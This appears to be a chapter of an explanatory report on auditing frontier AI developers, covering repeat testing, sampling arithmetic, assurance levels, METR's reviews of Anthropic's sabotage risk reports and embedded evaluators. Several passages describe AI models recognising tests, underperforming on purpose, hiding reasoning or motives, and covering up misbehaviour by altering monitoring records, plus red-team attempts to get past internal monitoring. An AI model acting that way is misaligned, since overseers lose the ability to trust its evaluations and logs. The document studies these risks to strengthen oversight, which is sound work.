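An auditor can expose either kind of gap by repeating a test in two ways. If the auditor uses the same checkpoint, tools and number of attempts, the model should again succeed on about 12 tasks. If it succeeds on 40, staff may have published an unusually low run. But an exact repeat also reproduces any weakness in the test, so the auditor should run it again with better tools and more time. If the model then succeeds on 60, and nobody at the company knew it could, the auditor has found a knowledge gap.

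Repeating a test is less useful if the model distorts the result. A model that recognises the test, or underperforms on purpose, may do so both times, and two matching low scores would then be no better evidence than one. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors look for deliberate underperformance by examining the model's internal workings as well as its answers, though this requires much deeper access.

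Auditors can confirm some facts with people outside the company, as financial auditors do when they write directly to a client's bank. An AI auditor could ask a testing contractor when it delivered its results, or ask a cloud provider how much computing power the developer used. In the case of the German wiki, the evidence that someone on OpenAI's network had visited on 21 June did not depend on what OpenAI said. Outside confirmation helps establish dates and find undisclosed work, but no outsider can confirm what executives believed.

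Auditors need private interviews to uncover doubts that nobody wrote down. An auditor might ask a tester what they concluded, whom they told and what they expected the system card to say, before showing them the company's answers. The auditor would then ask the executive who approved the card similar questions. If the tester was worried and the executive never heard about it, the cause is probably structural secrecy. If the executive did hear about it but can't point to any evidence that resolved the worry, the card may have a reporting gap. Records or colleagues need to support what any one person remembers.

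The last method is to check without warning whether a safeguard is working. Anthropic's biological-weapon filters did not run on its contractors' conversations for eleven months. On any day in that period, an inspector who asked to see the filters' results for a few of those conversations would have found the lapse. An announced inspection might have found it too, since Anthropic says it hadn't noticed the lapse. Surprise matters more when a company knows about a problem and could hide it during an announced inspection.

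### What a random sample can miss

A long system card or risk report contains hundreds of claims, and an auditor may have time to check only some of them. If 5% of a large set of claims are unsupported, each claim that the auditor picks at random has a 95% chance of being sound. The chance that 59 random picks are all sound is 0.95^59, or just under 5%, so:

chance of finding at least one unsupported claim = 1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 95%

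An auditor who checks 59 claims and finds nothing wrong can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of the claims are unsupported. The auditor would need to check 299 claims and find nothing wrong to be equally confident that the rate is below 1%.

This calculation treats every claim as equally important. Suppose a risk report makes 1,000 claims, and the only false one is that agents in security tests can't reach the internet. If most of the danger depends on that claim, the report is badly misleading, although 99.9% of its claims are true. A random sample of 59 claims has only a 5.9% chance of including the false one. The auditor would have to check 950 to have a 95% chance of finding it. If the developer had left the subject out, even checking all 1,000 claims wouldn't reveal the problem.

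A better plan is to check every claim that would change the conclusion if it were false, and to sample the rest. If there are 20 such claims, the auditor needs 79 checks, 20 for those claims and 59 for the sample. The auditor must first identify the critical claims, which can be difficult. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR criticised Anthropic for not making clear which evidence was critical to its argument.

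The same arithmetic applies to omissions if the auditor samples the records instead of the document. If 5% of the test runs on a complete list are missing from the card without good reason, a random sample of 59 runs will probably include at least one of them. A single hidden run is as hard to find this way as a single false claim, so the auditor should start with the runs most likely to matter, such as the largest runs and those that staff stopped early.

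### Four levels of assurance

An auditor's access determines how many of these methods they can use. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to help readers judge how much confidence an audit justifies. Each level includes the access of the levels below it.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Main access | What auditors could find | What they could still miss |
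|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a model, with filters on or off; its written reasoning; some internal documents; key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring conflicts between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; practice that differs from the paperwork; concealment |
| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training and test logs; records of decisions, incidents and computing power; staff in several departments | Cherry-picked test results; careless safety practices | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; skilled fraud |
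| 3: high | Years; several million dollars a year | The internals of every model; any system or decision; continuing access to messages about safety | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; inspections of hardware; unannounced visits by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

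The biggest step is between the second and third levels. Auditors at the first level accept most of what the company tells them. At the second, they rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, but still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. An audit at either level can therefore uncover many honest mistakes and some selective reporting, but a clean result is only weak evidence that a determined company hid nothing.

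In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only the first level achievable. They expected the second to be feasible by the middle of the year, the third perhaps in early 2027 and the fourth perhaps in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. A lack of money is unlikely to be the obstacle for the largest developers.

They also warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor draws a wrong conclusion about the company from a correct finding about what was examined. For instance, the auditor might test the flagship product while staff use a riskier model internally, or test a version whose filters the company later loosens. A perfect audit of the models OpenAI was selling in July would have missed the prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face.

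At the highest levels, auditors would look for omissions by accounting for computing power, sampling logs at random, comparing public documents with private ones, and receiving reports through protected whistleblower channels. If a company refused access without a good reason, they would treat the refusal as a bad sign, as financial auditors do. The unravelling argument would then be somewhat stronger, because silence would again count as bad news.

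Deep access carries a security risk because someone could steal a company's secrets from any auditor who has them. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Companies can reduce the risk by having auditors work on site or on monitored company laptops. Brundage and colleagues also describe protected computing environments that let an auditor test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets, but developers had tried these only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

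The four levels are a proposal, and nobody has shown that auditors at a higher level find more in practice. Several of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that assess AI developers, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have a stake in its adoption. They acknowledge that financial auditors, who have far more experience, failed to prevent the scandals at Enron and Wirecard.

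### Checking compliance

In a narrower kind of audit, the auditor checks only whether a company follows its own safety framework. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), Homewood and colleagues argue for giving this job to an independent outsider. They distinguish it from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risk.

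A company can pass the first review, which checks compliance, and still fail the second. If its framework requires a hacking test before each release and staff run one every time, the company has complied even if the test is far too easy. A compliance review is therefore good at finding decoupling but likely to miss knowledge gaps.

Homewood and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, had already committed to such reviews. Reviewers will have trouble with ambiguous rules. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, a reviewer might have found no violation under OpenAI's reading of its framework but a serious one under the Midas Project's reading. Reviewers in such cases would need to publish the interpretation they used.

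### METR's first review of a risk report

The most detailed public examples of audits are METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. The first covered *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which argued that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with a review by its own staff and one by METR.

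METR spent about ten weeks on its review in 2025. It saw the full report, a draft of the internal review, samples of test data and the evidence behind an earlier decision about the danger of Claude Opus 4. It judged that Anthropic's redactions were small, clearly marked and justified on balance.

METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its conclusion depended on, including that the company had not trained the model to hide an ability. One question was whether training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought. If a developer penalises a model for writing down suspicious reasoning, the model may stop writing it down without behaving any better. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of the report.

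Anthropic seems not to have known that its first answer was wrong, because it looked again and reported evidence against itself. Comparing the report with the checklist would not have exposed the error, since the two agreed. METR found it only by asking for the evidence behind the answer.

Other checks were weaker. METR wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, to look for misrepresentations. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat system and let METR contact other staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. That interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies. If one in ten of the relevant employees knew of a problem and would talk about it, a single random interview would have only a 10% chance of finding it, and it would take 22 interviews to reach 90%.

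METR also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It asked whether any whistleblower had raised concerns about the report, and Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of breaches related to sabotage. METR couldn't publish the answers to the checklist, so readers have to trust its judgement of them.

METR agreed that the risk was low, but disputed parts of the argument. It thought Anthropic was too confident that Opus 4's awareness of being tested had not distorted the alignment results. The model might have learned to recognise tests, or to hide its motives, without ever writing about it. METR also thought Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage.

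METR's published review of Anthropic's report lists three significant issues and nine minor ones. An earlier draft listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, many of which Anthropic fixed before publication. This improved the report, but readers of the final versions can't see what Anthropic would have published without METR's review. They could easily credit Anthropic with candour or care that came from METR.

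### Later reviews

In March 2026 METR began publishing reviews of both the original and the revised text, with Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). It did so again in May for the section on automated research. This lets outsiders see what the auditor changed. In May, for example, METR (2026) criticised the miscounted survey answer only in its review of the original text, because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

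METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the March review of the revised text, shows how much an audit can depend on private correspondence with the developer. Anthropic had used an automated scan to check whether its training tasks rewarded models for seeking power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks and that staff had done a basic manual check of those. It also disclosed mistakes in an experiment on whether Opus 4.6 could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed, and said the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors.

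METR agreed that the overall risk was very low, but it was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. Its two main objections were that the model might have recognised many of the alignment tests as artificial, and that the evidence for a limit on the model's abilities was thin.

That agreement supports the report less than the phrase "agreed with Anthropic" suggests. METR wrote that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Its agreement in May about automated research also rested partly on evidence from after the model's release.

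Anthropic could have blocked the entire May review. According to METR, the company made no redactions and let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders might have noticed if it never appeared. METR wants future agreements to let companies redact secrets but not veto a whole review. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a joint assessment of four developers, already met that standard because none of the companies had the right to approve it. METR cautions that the project was still not designed to provide robust accountability.

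These reviews also cover only parts of Anthropic's reports. METR did not review the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. According to its list of publications, METR published reviews of two sections of the August report in October and November. By then METR had much better access to Anthropic.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to bring outside evaluators into the company permanently, and Sam Altman soon promised that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who is always on site can, for instance, check a safeguard on an ordinary workday.

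Anthropic has gone further so far. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch story, adds that Anthropic encourages staff to talk to the six as they would to colleagues who work on alignment.

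Anthropic has three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First, including SecureBio | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic may require redactions |
| Third, so far only METR | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

Evaluators in the upper two tiers can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what it covers. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

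Even METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Without customer data, it is harder to check how well Anthropic detects misuse by customers. Legal privilege could hide part of the internal assessment, because a discussion about how to word a risk may be privileged if the company was seeking legal advice. There are good reasons to withhold customer data and privileged information, so evaluators should report how often they run into these limits.

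"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. The arithmetic partly supports him. Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts each week, and the six would get through 600 of them if each read 20 per working day. A random sample of 600 would have about a 95% chance of catching a type of misbehaviour that occurred in 0.5% of the flagged transcripts, but it would almost certainly miss a single disastrous transcript.

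### Who pays the auditor

METR takes no money from developers for this work, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Donors can fund this kind of independence on a small scale. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. This arrangement is more awkward because the two companies already ran a joint business group, and a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

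A harsh report might cost Accenture far more than the audit fee, though an auditor in its position could still do honest work, and its specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the project. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. At their third level, someone other than the developer would have to pay for the audit.

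A developer can withhold access, so an auditor that refuses payment still isn't fully independent. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that experts were concerned because both companies choose their own evaluators.

### OpenAI's narrower agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the main terms.

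| Evaluator | Subject | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; a second project is not final |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks at first; no public results about internal-only models |
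| Goodfire | What the internal workings of models reveal during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These are useful projects on important questions. Apollo, for example, will test OpenAI's claim that its models have never tried to subvert its safeguards during internal use. Readers now have only OpenAI's word for this. But thezvi argues that the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators can't read the company's internal chat and can talk only to certain staff, and none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI calls the projects a first phase.

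One of Apollo's terms weakens private interviews, because Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. A tester's unwritten doubt about a system card might therefore stay private. However, OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

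Auditors also learn much less from interviews if employees are afraid to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

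Evaluators can also test a safeguard by attacking it. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to get past OpenAI's internal monitoring for misaligned behaviour, and found several new weaknesses. Such tests help auditors decide how far to trust a company's logs. METR warned in October that AI systems had begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect their monitoring tools as critical security systems. Without that protection, a model could alter the records, and an auditor could match every claim to them without noticing.

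### Voluntary pledges and legal duties

In an accord signed at the White House on 29 September, six technology companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and evaluators still have no uniform rules to follow. A company could arguably keep the pledge by hiring one firm for a few weeks to examine a subject the company chooses. OpenAI presents its four November agreements as fulfilling the accord, and thezvi finds that plausible, though he thinks they break Altman's earlier promise.

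Illinois will require audits from 2028, and California has a law on AI auditors. The Decoder reports that in June Amodei called for mandatory outside testing of AI models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and for a government agency that could block dangerous models.

A legal duty to undergo audits prevents a developer from cancelling one when it expects bad news, but it doesn't guarantee a good audit. If the developer can choose the auditor and limit the work to claims it has already published, the auditor may never learn what the developer omitted. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a separate body, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies, to supervise AI auditors. It would set standards, subject to final government approval, and could revoke the accreditation of auditors who failed to meet them.
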